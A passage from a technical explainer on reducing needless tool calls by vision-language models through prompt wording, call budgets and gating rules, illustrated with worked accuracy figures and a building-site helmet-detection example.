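The easiest change is to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told their model to answer directly if it had enough information. Mao and colleagues' prompt lists the kind of evidence each tool supplies, such as text reading for small print and counting assistance for quantities. Both groups also trained their models, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. A builder can also require the model to state in one sentence before each call which detail is missing, similar to the hints in ReVPT's training examples. A paired test can then check whether this reduces calls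 without lowering accuracy.

A call budget limits the damage from repeated calls. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most four calls per question, and Peng and colleagues allowed six. Builders can choose their own limit by running the labelled images with limits of zero, one, two and four calls and keeping the lowest one that does not reduce accuracy. As in the earlier tests, the program should force the model to answer when it reaches the limit.

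A gate is code that decides whether the model may call the tool. The simplest gate decides by type of request. Grouping Zhao and colleagues' ten runs per question by type shows where the tool helps, and the program can omit the tool schema from all other prompts. Two hundred labelled questions would take 2,000 runs.

Object size is another useful signal. On V*, Peng and colleagues' method beat answer-only training by 15.8 points for the smallest third of targets, 3.1 for the middle third and 9.4 for the largest. On the building site, the program could call crop-and-zoom only for "person" boxes less than, say, 100 pixels high. The man at the mixer, whose box is 300 pixels high, would not need a crop, but the man on the roof probably would.

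A gate can also use the model's own answers. The program asks the model the same question three times without tools and allows a tool call only if the answers differ. This misses questions that the model gets wrong the same way every time, so the gate needs testing on labelled images.

In the previous section's example of 100 questions, the model called a tool on 50, which fixed 12 answers and broke 5. Suppose a gate blocks 16 of the 20 calls on questions the model already gets right, and 10 of the 30 on questions it gets wrong. If the changed answers are spread evenly within each group, the remaining 24 calls fix 8 answers and break 1. The net gain is still seven answers, with about half as many calls.

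For the helmet task, the gate should apply to optional steps such as enlarging a crop or trying another phrase. The first search for "person" should run on every photograph, because it costs less than half a cent and wrongly skipping it could cause every later check to miss a worker.
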